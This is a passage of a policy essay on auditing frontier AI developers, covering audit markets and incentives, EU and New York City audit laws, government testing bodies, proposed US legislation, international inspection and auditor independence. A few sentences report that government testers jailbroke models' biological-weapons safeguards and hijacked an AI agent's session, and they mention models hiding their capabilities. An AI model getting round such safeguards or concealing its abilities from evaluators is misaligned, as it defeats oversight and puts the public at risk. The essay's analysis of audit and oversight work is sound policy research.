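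The market for basic audits of these six companies would be about the size of METR. That could pay for one decent organisation, or two or three small ones, but hardly for a profession with its own training and research. More thorough audits would enlarge the market. Brundage and colleagues put an AAL-2 audit at $1 million or more, so 24 of them would cost at least $24 million and support about 52 people at AVERI's rate. The companies could easily afford either bill, but the market is small because there are few of them and they buy little auditing.

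### Nobody can tell a careful auditor from a careless one

Customers usually notice when a product is bad, but a bad audit can look exactly like a good one until something goes wrong, especially when much of the evidence is secret. Careful auditors have higher costs, and buyers who can't see the difference won't pay more, so careless auditors can undercut the careful ones. If the company under audit is the one paying, it may not want the most careful auditor even if it can tell which one that is.

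*Both eyes open* (Bova and colleagues, 2024) models what happens when a government wants to subsidise good audits but can't tell which auditors are good. Each auditor decides whether to be careful or careless. Careful auditors spend money on tools and talent and, in the main example, catch an unsafe company 60 per cent of the time, while careless ones spend nothing extra and catch nobody. The AI companies see which kind of auditor they have and then decide whether to develop their systems safely. Skipping safety makes a company one and a half times as fast, which usually lets it beat a safe rival to market, but the company may also cause a disaster and lose the prize. An unsafe company that is caught has to slow down.

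Sometimes a company benefits from skipping safety measures even though society would be better off if the company took them. In these cases, a careful auditor can make safety the better choice for the company. The question is how to get auditors to be careful.

The government can pay auditors in two ways. Under what the paper calls "Adversarial Incentives", it pays them a bounty for each unsafe company they catch. Under "Vigilant Incentives", it pays every auditor up front and takes the money back from those who let an unsafe company through. The table shows an auditor's profit under the paper's formulas, with the cost of being careful set to 1 and the government's payment set to 1.2.

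| What the AI companies do | Bounty, careful auditor | Bounty, careless auditor | Upfront payment, careful auditor | Upfront payment, careless auditor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always develop safely | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| Never develop safely | −0.28 | 0 | −0.57 | 0 |
| Develop safely only if the auditor is careful | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |

Much of the value of an audit lies in deterring bad behaviour, but a bounty doesn't reward deterrence, because the government pays only when an auditor catches something. If companies adapt to their auditors, as in the bottom row, a careful auditor has nobody to catch. It earns no bounty and ends up worse off than a careless auditor, which has spent nothing. Auditors learn to stop investing, companies learn that they can cut corners again, and the market for good audits never develops. Offering a bigger bounty doesn't help, since nobody collects it.

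With the upfront payment, a careful auditor in the bottom row keeps its 1.2 and ends up 0.2 ahead, while a careless one has to give the money back. The payment only has to exceed the extra cost of being careful. However, careful auditors do better than careless ones only in this row. Careless auditors earn more when companies always behave well, so standards slip, and even careful auditors lose money when companies never do, because they miss too many violations. In the simulations, where players tend to copy their more successful peers, many but not all auditors became careful. The payments also slowed some companies whose work carried little risk.

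These results depend on strong assumptions. Bova and colleagues assume that the government forces every company to hire an auditor, so their model doesn't explain how demand for audits would arise without a mandate. They also assume that companies can see how good their auditor is, and that careful auditing loses money without a subsidy. Vigilant Incentives only work if the government finds out when an auditor has missed something. This is hard to count on in frontier AI, where a missed danger might stay hidden for years. The model also has 50 AI companies, and the incentives helped less when that number was cut to about ten, which is discouraging because frontier AI has even fewer.

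The warning about bounties seems more robust than the proposed solution, but it applies less when companies break rules by mistake, because then even a very good auditor has something to find. METR found plenty to criticise in Anthropic's risk reports without anyone suspecting Anthropic of cheating. Adding a modest reward for finding such problems to a guaranteed fee might do little harm, but Bova and colleagues found that mixing the two incentives weakened the good effects of the upfront payment.

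### Auditors can be sued

Fear of lawsuits may also keep firms out. A critical audit could lower a developer's share price or cause a backlash against its products, which gives the developer a reason to sue. Auditors usually have much less capital than developers or insurers, as Brundage and colleagues point out, so they would struggle to survive a large claim. It is hard to know how often auditors turn down risky work for this reason, because firms rarely announce the jobs they decline.

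Independent researchers face a related problem even without a contract. Developers' terms of service forbid many kinds of misuse, and a researcher testing whether a chatbot will help with a crime can look like a criminal. The developer may suspend the researcher's account or threaten legal action.

Legislators could protect auditors with a "safe harbor", a rule that shields people from lawsuits if they meet certain conditions. Brundage and colleagues want it to cover only auditors who act in good faith and follow established best practices, so that victims still have someone to sue. Developers could offer some of this protection themselves by giving researchers written permission to test and promising not to retaliate.

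### Why fixing one problem isn't enough

Many of the obvious remedies depend on something that is also missing. A safe harbor for auditors who follow best practices requires agreement on what those practices are. Insurers could require developers to buy audits, but they want to see audit results first. Under the EU's code of practice, a developer's duty to use outside evaluators depends partly on whether it can find qualified ones, so the shortage of auditors can excuse developers from hiring them, even though that demand would end the shortage.

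Good engineers also have little reason to leave a developer for a profession with six potential clients. Without them, auditors find it harder to show that they deserve deep access, and without that access they don't get the practice they need to develop good criteria. Developers can then say, with some justification, that the available audits aren't worth much.

Outside pressure could break this circle, most obviously a law that makes audits compulsory. Lawmakers have already tried this in two laws on related technologies.

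### Compulsory audits in the European Union

Article 37 of the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires the largest online platforms and search engines to pay for an independent audit every year. The auditor must judge with "a reasonable level of assurance" whether the company has met all its obligations under the Act, including those on advertising and recommendation algorithms. *Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits* (2024) describes the DSA and the UK's Online Safety Act as foundations for a new industry of algorithmic auditing.

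Established accounting firms did most of the first round of audits under the Digital Services Act. EY audited Facebook, Instagram, YouTube, Pinterest and Snapchat, KPMG audited TikTok, and Deloitte audited LinkedIn, according to DSA Observatory's *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (2025). *Doing Audits Right?* (2025) also lists EY reports on Apple's App Store and on Google's Search, Maps, Play and Shopping among its references. The only smaller firms to win audits were FTI Consulting, which audited X, and Holistic AI, which audited Wikipedia. Tech Policy Press' *5 things to know about the Digital Services Act's first risk assessments* notes that many of the big firms already had relationships with the platforms.

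The law created a large and urgent demand. The accounting firms already had thousands of staff, standard procedures and enough other clients that independence limits didn't worry them. A specialist firm would have had to build all of that very quickly.

The law requires an audit report to include the main findings, any third parties the auditor consulted, and an opinion that is "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative" (*Auditing Recommender Systems*, 2023). If the opinion is not "positive", the auditor must also recommend specific measures and a timeframe for them. As in accounting, the company makes a formal claim and the auditor tests it. In the report on YouTube, Google (2024) included a statement in which its managers take sole responsibility for the platform's controls and report on its compliance.

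In the first year, 18 of the 19 platforms received a "negative" audit report, according to van Rietschoten, van Beemdelust and Klein Tank (2024), who work for KPMG. The platforms had chosen and paid these auditors, so the results show that auditors can report against their own clients. It probably helped that the auditors had a list of legal obligations to check and knew that the European Commission, which enforces the Act, would read the results. But a reader can't judge how serious the failures were from a single verdict on so many obligations.

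Critics have mostly objected to the quality of the audits. DSA Observatory found the reports long, repetitive and in many ways "not very ambitious". Its *DSA Audits* notes that most of the audit firms' experience is in financial and sustainability reporting. It also compares how auditors of eight platforms checked the obligation to let users, such as influencers, declare when a post is advertising. All eight platforms had passed, although their auditors interpreted the obligation differently and checked it with varying rigour. *Beyond the Checkbox* (2026), which examined first-round audits of platforms including Facebook, Instagram and TikTok, likewise found inconsistent approaches and no methods suited to complex algorithms.

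A legal duty to be audited also didn't stop companies from changing auditors. X replaced FTI Consulting for the second round of audits. DSA Observatory's *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (2025) describes this as an apparent attempt to reset an already fragile accountability mechanism. EY, Deloitte and KPMG have been trying to establish norms for DSA audits through their own coalition, the European Contact Group. When lawmakers leave the audit criteria vague, the firms with the most clients are well placed to define them.

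The market seems to be lasting. KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) covers second-round audits of 21 platforms and two search engines. Yearly audits now also apply to codes of conduct on subjects such as hate speech and disinformation (Gjorgjiev, de Vries and van Rietschoten, 2026). The EU has shown that a legal duty can produce regular audits within a couple of years, though this doesn't tell us whether the audits examine the algorithms well.

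### Compulsory audits in New York City

New York City's Local Law 144 came into force in July 2023 and covers software that employers use to screen or rank job applicants. An employer that uses such a tool must have an independent auditor check it for bias every year, post a summary of the results on its website, and notify applicants.

The required calculation divides the lower selection rate by the higher to give an "impact ratio". If 100 men and 100 women apply and the tool advances 50 men and 40 women, the selection rates are 0.5 and 0.4, and the impact ratio is 0.8. US regulators have traditionally treated a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer with a very low ratio complies as long as it publishes the figure.

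Few employers published audits of their hiring software. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) reports that 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers in late 2023, as a job seeker might, and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. The sample was mostly employers that hire Cornell graduates, so other parts of the job market may differ, but 18 is very few for a city where the use of hiring software is thought to be widespread.

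The other 373 employers may not have broken the law. The rules apply only if the software outweighs every other factor in a decision or can overrule a human. Each employer judges for itself whether its software meets this test, so two employers can use the same product and reach opposite answers. Of 26 employers that replied to a follow-up survey, 23 said the law didn't apply to them. Wright and colleagues coined the term "null compliance" for this situation, in which outsiders can't tell whether a missing audit is a violation.

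Several auditors said they had clients who paid for audits and then hid them, and one employer took down a report that showed ratios below 0.8 for two groups. Hiding an audit could be a sensible choice for an employer, because the fines come to at most $547,500 a year, while a published record of bias could support a much more expensive discrimination case. Only nine of the 386 ratios in the published reports were below 0.8, although auditors said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, score below that level.

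The law did bring some specialist auditors into business. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, looked for every audit up to November 2024 and found 116, in 44 reports by 11 auditors. Three firms, Holistic AI, DCI Consulting Group and BABL AI, produced more than half of the reports. When Groves and colleagues (2024), in *Auditing Work*, interviewed 16 people involved in these audits, the big firms that dominate DSA audits were not doing this work, perhaps because it was too small to interest them.

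Those interviews show that people in the profession hadn't agreed on what an auditor does. Some firms carried out audits, some prepared companies for them, some advised on how to fix problems, and some certified that others had done an audit properly. Some interviewees thought that an auditor should never give advice, while others sold it alongside the audit. Two found that wider consulting paid better than helping with audits. In a few cases, employers used another department of their own company as the auditor and called it independent.

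Access was a problem here too. The law puts the duty on employers, but the software vendors often hold the data, so auditors had to press them for it. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) points out that the rules let the auditor decide how to get access, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. One auditor told Groves and colleagues that it would be very easy to pick the rows of data that gave "stellar results", but that the auditor's own firm would not.

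Some of the published audits were very poor. Gerchick and colleagues found audits that used a random number generator to invent applicants' scores. In 83 per cent of audits, some applicants' race or sex was missing, and many ratios that looked acceptable could have been below 0.8, depending on who those applicants were. More than half of the audits reported at least one ratio above 1, which is impossible because the law's definition divides by the highest rate. The researchers could find a 2024 successor for only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023.

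Nobody was checking the auditors' work closely. The department that enforces New York City's AI hiring law reviewed 32 companies' published audits and found one problem. The New York State Comptroller's office reviewed the same audits and found at least 17 possible violations, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The department relied on complaints, but 75 per cent of the Comptroller's test calls to the city's hotline never reached the department. It has since agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations. Columbia News Service's *City’s Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) reports that some employers had stopped using the tools altogether.

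The biggest difference between the two laws is who decides which companies need an audit. EU officials designate the platforms, and the designated platforms were audited, whereas New York employers decided for themselves. A law for frontier AI, such as the audit bills that US legislators proposed in 2026, could follow the EU's approach fairly easily because there are so few frontier developers. Setting the audit criteria would be much harder. New York required only a few simple ratios, and auditors still got them wrong or made up the data. Whether a model could help someone build a weapon is a far more difficult question, and a legal duty to answer it would achieve little unless someone competent also checked the auditors' work.

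## Could governments or an international body do the auditing?

Governments could do the auditing themselves, as they already do in some industries. Drug regulators examine trial data before a medicine goes on sale, and aviation officials help to certify new aircraft. A public auditor also wouldn't depend on fees from only six clients, a market so small that it discourages specialist firms. But governments leave other audits, such as those of company accounts, to private firms, and it isn't obvious which approach is right for AI.

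### When officials do the work

*Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) compared nine audit regimes to see when officials do the auditing. Eight are American and cover aircraft, medical software, company accounts, securities, radio devices, and cybersecurity at nuclear plants, power grids and defence contractors. The ninth is the EU's regime for large online platforms.

Stein and colleagues derive a three-step logic from these cases. A policymaker first asks how critical the audit is. An audit is critical if a failure could badly hurt outsiders, if the risks are poorly understood, if checking the company's claims is expensive, or if the auditor must handle sensitive information. The more of these conditions hold, the more the auditor's independence matters, which favours a public body or an auditor appointed by one. Stein and colleagues would let a company choose its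 own auditor only where the risks are well understood and the tests are standardised.

Next, the policymaker asks who has the staff, skills and access to do the audits, or could acquire them efficiently. Officials can't examine every new radio device, so private laboratories do it. Officials can more easily audit an industry of a few large companies. Finally, the policymaker matches auditors to tasks. Designing a test, collecting the evidence and judging it are separate tasks, so one audit can involve both officials and private firms.

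The table shows the average score for each of seven US regimes on features such as risk, secrecy and market concentration, where 1 is low and 3 is high. Regimes with higher scores tend to involve officials more. The table also shows how many audit staff each public body has, and how many it would have if its industry were as large as the US generative AI industry in 2024, which Stein and colleagues put at $25 billion.

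| Regime | Average score | Public audit staff | Staff scaled to AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear cybersecurity | 2.66 | 40 | 1,250–2,000 |
| Aviation | 2.43 | 1,800 | 600–900 |
| Medical devices | 2.29 | 1,200 | 100–200 |
| Power grid cybersecurity | 1.86 | Under 30 | 250–400 |
| Securities | 1.5 | 30 | Under 30 |
| Accounting | 1.43 | Under 30 | Under 30 |
| Radio devices | 1.43 | Under 30 | Under 30 |
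| Advanced AI | 1.7–2.86 | | Hundreds (estimate) |

AI's possible scores cover most of the table, from near securities at the low end to above nuclear cybersecurity at the high end. The method therefore can't settle whether AI could be catastrophic. It is more useful for working out what follows if AI is that dangerous.

For that case, Stein and colleagues recommend that public bodies take part directly in tests that concern critical risks, need access to a model's internals, and involve sensitive information. Private firms could do most governance and security reviews, along with standard tests through the public interface. Public bodies would accredit those firms and penalise bad work.

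The staffing estimate of "100s" for a jurisdiction as large as the US or EU is rougher. Scaling by revenue turns 40 nuclear specialists into as many as 2,000, and Stein and colleagues acknowledge that revenue is a poor guide to the number of audits. The accounting figure also looks too low, since the PCAOB alone employs hundreds of people. But a different calculation gives a similar answer. Stein and colleagues assume that collecting evidence on a single threat could take up to a dozen auditors. If a government wanted to test for four threats at the six companies that signed the White House pledge, with a separate team for each threat at each company, it would need 12 × 4 × 6 = 288 people. It would need only 48 if one team per threat moved from company to company, but the companies would then have to wait their turn.

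Stein and colleagues studied who does the audits and did not measure whether they work. Aviation has one of the most involved public bodies in their sample, yet the US aviation regulator had delegated much of the certification of the Boeing 737 MAX to Boeing's own employees before two crashes killed 346 people. Even officials with the legal power to make the final decision won't learn much if they depend on the company for the evidence.

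### Who should test for weapons?

The three-step logic fairly clearly makes an audit critical when a developer claims that its safeguards block any meaningful help with biological weapons. If the claim is false, the victims could be people who have never used the product. Nobody knows exactly how much a chatbot's advice adds to a would-be attacker's chances, and finding out may require laboratory trials with volunteers. The test questions are also dangerous, because a good set amounts to a list of the hardest steps in making a weapon.

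Governments also have classified knowledge that auditors need to recognise dangerous answers, particularly about nuclear weapons. A private company can't simply assemble such secrets, so Anthropic has worked with the US National Nuclear Security Administration since 2024 to assess nuclear risks from its models. There are also few frontier models to test, so the number of audits shouldn't overwhelm a public body.

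Officials with security clearances could therefore write the most sensitive questions, test the model with its filters removed, and decide whether the answers amount to meaningful help. They could appoint outside specialists such as SecureBio to supply the biologists they lack. An ordinary audit firm could check whether the company followed its own release policy, since that mostly requires reading records and interviewing staff.

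Stein and colleagues suggest that senior people from the developer might join the team for such tests. That could save a lot of time because the developer's engineers know how to get the most out of their model, but they shouldn't also help decide whether it passed.

### What public testers do now

The UK government's AI Security Institute, founded in 2023, is the most developed public body testing AI models. It has no legal power to enter a company or demand a model, so its access depends on agreements with developers. By December 2025 it had tested more than 30 models and got past the safeguards of every system it had tried to break. But breaking the safeguards was getting harder. Its experts needed about ten minutes to find a general method for getting biological weapons advice from one model, and more than seven hours for another released six months later.

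The US counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. Congress gave its predecessor $10 million for 2024, roughly an eighth of the UK institute's annual budget. A June 2026 draft bill, the Great American AI Act, would authorise $100 million a year for CAISI from 2027 to 2029, according to Your AI Reference's *Congress unveils 269-page Great American AI Act* (2026).

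Both institutes have found problems that developers then fixed. In 2025 CAISI discovered two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer for its user. An attacker who combined them with a trick for hijacking the agent could take control of the user's session about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. The UK institute sent OpenAI more than a dozen reports on weaknesses in the company's safeguards against biological misuse. Anthropic redesigned part of its safeguards after government testers found a general way around them.

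The developers had invited these testers and wanted to fix the flaws. Such tests can improve a product, but a developer that wants to hide something can decline to take part or limit what the testers see.

An executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, gave the US government a second way to get access to AI companies' models. A developer may ask the government whether a model it is building is a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides after consulting other officials, using classified tests of the model's hacking ability. If the model qualifies, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before sharing it with other "trusted partners", which the government helps to choose. Those partners may get the model well before the public does, although news reports often described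 the government's access as coming a month before public release.

The order does not require anyone to take part, and one of its clauses rules out reading it as a licensing requirement. It also covers only the ability to attack computers. A model that knew a great deal about pathogens but was poor at hacking would not qualify, so the order does little to test the biological weapons claim.

The EU has the strongest legal powers. Since August 2026 its AI Office, part of the European Commission, has been able to demand documents from developers of general-purpose AI. If the documents are not enough to judge whether a developer is complying with the AI Act, or if the Office wants to investigate a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and can request access to source code. The Commission can restrict a model or have it withdrawn from the EU market,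 and can fine its developer up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The Commission plans a lighter approach for companies that have signed the EU code of practice and will concentrate on monitoring whether they follow it, according to LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*. This makes sense for the AI Office, which had around 125 staff in 2025, only some of whom worked on model safety. It also means the Office's right to examine a model is better suited to an investigation than to a routine yearly audit.

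### Bills that would give government the job

In 2025 US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed a compulsory testing programme in the Department of Energy, which runs the country's nuclear weapons laboratories. Developers of the most powerful AI systems would have to submit them for testing before release, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. MIRI, a research institute that warns of extinction from AI, calls the bill a great first step in *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act*, but objects that it doesn't require disclosure before training begins or before a company uses a model internally. A model can do harm while it is still inside the company, so a test just before release may come too late.

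The SAFE AI Act comes closer to meeting this objection. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published an outline of the bill in November 2026 and have since released a discussion draft. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report in *The strongest AI bills yet* that the bill would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before internal or external use. Models would have to meet safety standards set by the government, and the Commerce Secretary could block the release of any that seemed unacceptably dangerous. CAISI could also require developers to limit how fast their models' capabilities grow.

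These powers would make the evaluators very different from METR at Anthropic or Transluce at OpenAI, whose contracts let the companies decide much of what the evaluators see. Companies would also face civil penalties for violations, according to the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). However, apart from the emergency power to halt a model, most of the draft's measures would take effect only after 18 months. Hashim and colleagues consider this delay the draft's biggest problem, and it's hard to disagree when some developers release several models a year. But CAISI probably couldn't hire hundreds of evaluators much faster.

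In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, published in September 2026, Senator Adam Schiff argued for independent monitors inside AI companies. His MONITOR Act, introduced on 3 December, would require government approval before a developer releases an advanced model. Officials would decide whether to approve the release but would not run the tests themselves. The bill leaves most of the evidence collection to independent verification organisations, the licensed private bodies that also appear in the rival FRONTIER Act.

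An even more ambitious bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and other lawmakers would permanently ban superintelligent AI and create a Cabinet-level department to police the industry (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*). The states' experience suggests that such bills will struggle. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, which covers state laws up to June 2026, found that the most demanding proposals had made little progress, while modest ones that matched existing industry practice became law.

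The White House has so far preferred agreements to legislation. When it announced another executive order and a voluntary industry accord in September 2026, the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). The White House task force then had the companies hire external auditors and, as Stan reported, set January dates for control standards and board reviews. The US government can press for audits without offering to carry them out.

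### Arguments for and against a public auditor

The best argument for a public auditor is that it can act without the company's consent. An official with statutory powers can demand records and fine a company that withholds them, whereas a private contractor can publish a complaint and perhaps lose the client. An official can also see classified information. Because the company doesn't choose the auditor or negotiate the fee, the auditor doesn't need to please the company to be hired again.

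Even with legal powers, officials would have to develop new auditing methods, just as private auditors would. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) points out that the severe-risk evaluations and third-party audits in one proposed federal framework rely on methods that don't exist yet.

The most immediate difficulty is finding skilled staff, because governments pay much less than AI companies. The US Tech Force, a federal programme launched in December 2025 to recruit cyber talent, had hired only ten people by late May 2026, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026). Better pay would help, and so would short-term appointments for academics and company researchers. Stein and colleagues suggest keeping a pool of accredited experts whom the public body can call on quickly, and funding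 the system partly through industry fees. A compulsory levy would avoid some of the problems of the auditee-pays model, since no company could take its money elsewhere after a bad report. The UK institute has attracted strong technical staff, but it has had unusual freedom and political support.

Companies also worry about delay. An earlier draft of the June order asked for 90 days of access, and President Trump refused to sign a version in May because he feared it would weaken the US lead over China. Evaluators who work inside a company could reduce delays by starting before a model is finished. They would still need to be free to delay a release, because an auditor who must always finish on the company's schedule can't insist on seeing more.

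The political objections are harder to answer. Newsday (2026) quotes Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, who welcomed the June order but feared that the NSA director's discretion could let the government "weaponize" it against companies it is fighting. Anthropic, for example, was in a legal dispute with the Pentagon at the time. A government could also be too lenient with a company it likes, or with one whose models its armed forces need.

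A public auditor also may not be permanent. President Trump repealed many of the Biden administration's AI safeguards within hours of returning to office in 2025. His administration later renamed the US AI Safety Institute CAISI and put more emphasis on innovation and national security. Senator Mark Warner welcomed the June order but complained that the administration was redoing something it had "hastily dismantled".

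Secrecy makes these problems worse. In a letter of 9 September 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and 27 other groups asked the president to publish the framework officials had developed under the order. The groups ranged from the progressive Center for American Progress to the conservative Americans for Prosperity. They accepted that parts of the framework might have to stay confidential, but wanted to see its standards and procedures. They warned that if only the biggest companies knew the rules, the framework could shut out smaller ones and encourage capture, in which an overseer comes to serve those it oversees.

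A government that examines every leading model before anyone else also gains a lot of power. The NSA both protects American computer systems and breaks into foreign ones, so it may value the hacking abilities it is supposed to treat as a risk. A private auditor has a financial reason to please its client, but a government may have its own reasons for wanting a dangerous model to exist.

Supporters can reply that a government can put political pressure on private auditors too. They can also point to ordinary legal protections. The SAFE AI Act's sponsors promise due process, and a law could require published criteria, reasons for each decision, a quick appeal to a court, and reports to lawmakers from both parties. Another protection is to have people besides the officials who decide about a release examine the model. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) proposed roughly this in a second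 letter, to the Senate, which asked for binding government standards and compulsory independent audits.

These arguments support a public role in weapons tests much more strongly than a public monopoly on auditing. Secret information and legal powers matter most in those tests, where private firms have the least to offer. Reviews of how a company makes decisions need less secret information and would give officials more opportunities to interfere in a company they disliked.

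### Auditing across borders

A government can inspect only the companies in its jurisdiction, but a dangerous model can harm people anywhere. Other governments may also distrust a favourable report from the developer's home country. An international body could in principle solve both problems.

The closest thing to an international auditing body is the network of public AI institutes that the US launched in November 2024 with nine other members, including the UK, the European Commission, Japan and Kenya. In the network's first joint exercise, the US, UK and Singapore institutes all tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B to see how much their methods and results differed. A second exercise tested two models in ten languages, and a third examined AI agents.

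These exercises are useful because one country can't make much use of another's findings if their testers measure different things. But the network has no inspectors and can't compel a developer to do anything. The joint tests have relied heavily on models whose weights anyone can download, which avoids the question of who may enter a company.

An international body could do more without giving foreigners access to the companies by "auditing the national regulator", as happens in civil aviation. Auditors from the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency, visit each country's aviation authority and check whether it has adequate laws, enough qualified inspectors, sound procedures for licensing airlines, and a record of fixing the problems it finds. ICAO doesn't certify aircraft or inspect airlines itself.

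Such an audit can have consequences even though ICAO has no power to ground planes. In 2015 ICAO found that Thailand's authority had not properly checked airlines before certifying them, and Japan and South Korea responded by blocking new flights by Thai airlines. Thailand had to overhaul its authority and recertify its international carriers before ICAO removed its warning in 2017.

In 2023, Robert Trager (one of Stein's co-authors) and others proposed a similar arrangement for AI. An international organisation would certify countries whose regulators met agreed standards, and member countries would refuse to import AI products from uncertified ones. In the weapons case, the organisation's auditors might ask whether the British institute had a legal right to test each model, used adequate methods, and could stop a release after a bad result. They would not need to see the model or the dangerous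 questions.

The main weakness of this design is that it only works if there are national regulators for the auditors to examine. Under the rules of December 2026, the auditors would find that the UK and US institutes depend on voluntary access, and the auditors could do little except recommend new laws. They would also have to trust what a regulator told them about the companies, which would be hard to justify if the regulator and its companies both wanted to beat a foreign rival.

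Nuclear inspection goes further. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) enter facilities, measure nuclear material, install seals and cameras, and check whether any material is missing. Similar inspections might work for the large data centres that train frontier models, because these are hard to hide and use a lot of electricity. They would work less well for the models themselves, because a thief or a government can copy a model and leave the original in place. Even with a physical material to measure, the IAEA failed to discover Iraq's secret weapons programme before the 1991 Gulf War, in part because it mostly inspected sites that Iraq had declared. Many countries have since accepted wider inspection rights.

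The Non-Proliferation Treaty requires full inspections of countries without nuclear weapons, but not of the five it recognises as having them, which include the US and China. Most leading AI developers are based in those two countries, so an AI agreement that exempted them would leave out most of the companies it needed to cover.

Rival governments have strong reasons to refuse inspection. An inspector with enough access to rule out cheating might also learn how to train a better model, or find weaknesses to exploit in a conflict. Brundage and colleagues designed AAL-4 for such rivals, but it wasn't yet feasible at the start of 2026. The US government has also objected in principle, telling the UN Security Council in September 2025 that it rejected centralised international control of AI. A year later, technology executives were urging the UN to act, but a company risks little by supporting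 international rules while governments disagree so widely.

Some checking is possible without an agreement, because Chinese developers often publish their models' weights. CAISI tested models from the Chinese company DeepSeek in 2025 without needing permission. It could measure what those models do, but it couldn't learn what DeepSeek was building next or how the company decides what to release. China would also have little reason to accept the verdict of an American government agency.

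## Can private auditors stay independent of the companies they audit?

Even if governments took over the weapons tests, private auditors would probably do much of the remaining work, such as reviewing how a company makes decisions. These auditors would depend on the companies they judge. A commercial firm wants the fee, and a nonprofit that charges nothing still needs the company to give it access.

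### Firms and nonprofits

Accounting and certification firms are good at checking records and procedures, but most have little experience testing whether a model is hiding what it can do. Nonprofits such as METR have that experience but few staff. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, argues that AI audits need both kinds of expertise, and that neither automatically qualifies someone to assess every part of an AI system. Desai runs Schellman, the firm that certified Anthropic, so she has a commercial interest in the subject. Still, neither group seems able to do a full audit alone.

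| | Accounting and certification firms | Specialist nonprofits |
|---|---|---|
| Skill | Checking records, procedures and controls | Testing models and judging arguments about their safety |
| Scale | Up to many thousands of staff | A few dozen staff at most |
| Funding | Fees from the companies they audit | Mostly donations, plus free computing from AI companies |
| Staff ties | Colleagues may sell other services to the same client | Staff often come from AI companies or could get jobs there |
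| Cost of a harsh report | The client's future audit fees and other business | Access to the company's next models |

Nonprofits differ in whose money they take. METR has not accepted funding from AI companies, and it turns down donations from employees of frontier developers. AVERI accepts donations from current and former employees below executive rank, according to Fortune. Its other funders include the AI Underwriting Company, which could gain from more auditing.

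Refusing fees also makes it harder to hire. METR's founder, Elizabeth Barnes, explains that METR has to compete with frontier developers for staff. By contrast, Apollo Research (2026) announced in January 2026 that it was becoming a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose, because it expected to struggle to meet demand as a nonprofit. It also set up a separate team to build safety products. Nothing suggests that this has affected Apollo's evaluations, but a company that both evaluates developers and sells safety products may one day have to evaluate a customer.

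METR avoids that problem but still depends on the developers for access, and in its early days it had almost no bargaining power. *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role* explains that METR's work on GPT-4 and Claude should not count as auditing, because confidentiality agreements gave METR no right to disclose its findings and it lacked the access needed for a proper evaluation. METR has since produced a *Frontier Risk Report* on the dangers of AI agents inside the companies. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part, according to METR's *Why donate?*, but any of them could decline to take part in the next one.

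Brundage and colleagues warn that evaluators may feel pressure to soften their conclusions to keep their access. In one respect, a nonprofit has more to lose than a commercial firm. A large accounting firm could lose OpenAI as a client with little harm to its business, although the partner in charge of the account might suffer. If METR lost its access to OpenAI, it would lose much of what it exists to study.

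METR's record on independence is fairly reassuring. It publicly criticised Anthropic's reasoning in May 2026, and Anthropic still gave it access for eleven weeks that summer and autumn. A developer that shut out a well-known evaluator after a bad report would also look as if it had something to hide. But outsiders can't see which criticisms an evaluator left out, and developers could more easily drop a newer, lesser-known one.

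### How paying for an audit can shape it

When a company pays its own auditor, the audit can be biased even if no one offers a bribe. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) reviews evidence from many industries on how this happens.

Letting companies choose their own auditors can weaken the auditors' independence. When car owners can choose who inspects their car, they tend to pick lenient inspectors, and inspectors compete by becoming more lenient. An AI developer could similarly prefer an auditor who doesn't ask to see unreleased models.

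Hope of repeat business has a similar effect. Car owners are less likely to return to a testing station that failed them. In a study of nearly 17,000 supplier audits, auditors were more lenient at sites they had inspected before. Familiarity may explain this as much as money does, so a nonprofit that audits the same developer every year could have the same problem.

Auditors may also want to sell the client other services. Emissions testers with more opportunities to do so were more likely to pass cars that should have failed. Pay consultants recommended higher salaries for chief executives when they also sold the client other services. But another study found that opportunities to sell other services had no effect on independent expert reports for takeover targets. In AI, Desai worries about firms reviewing safety controls they helped design.

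Finally, a client can hire an honest auditor but limit what the auditor examines. HireVue, which sells software for assessing job candidates, commissioned an audit that reviewed the documentation for just one of its assessments and didn't independently test its data or models. People who wanted to read the report had to sign a confidentiality agreement. A frontier developer could likewise pay for an audit that accurately assesses its flagship chatbot's weapons filters but leaves out its other products.

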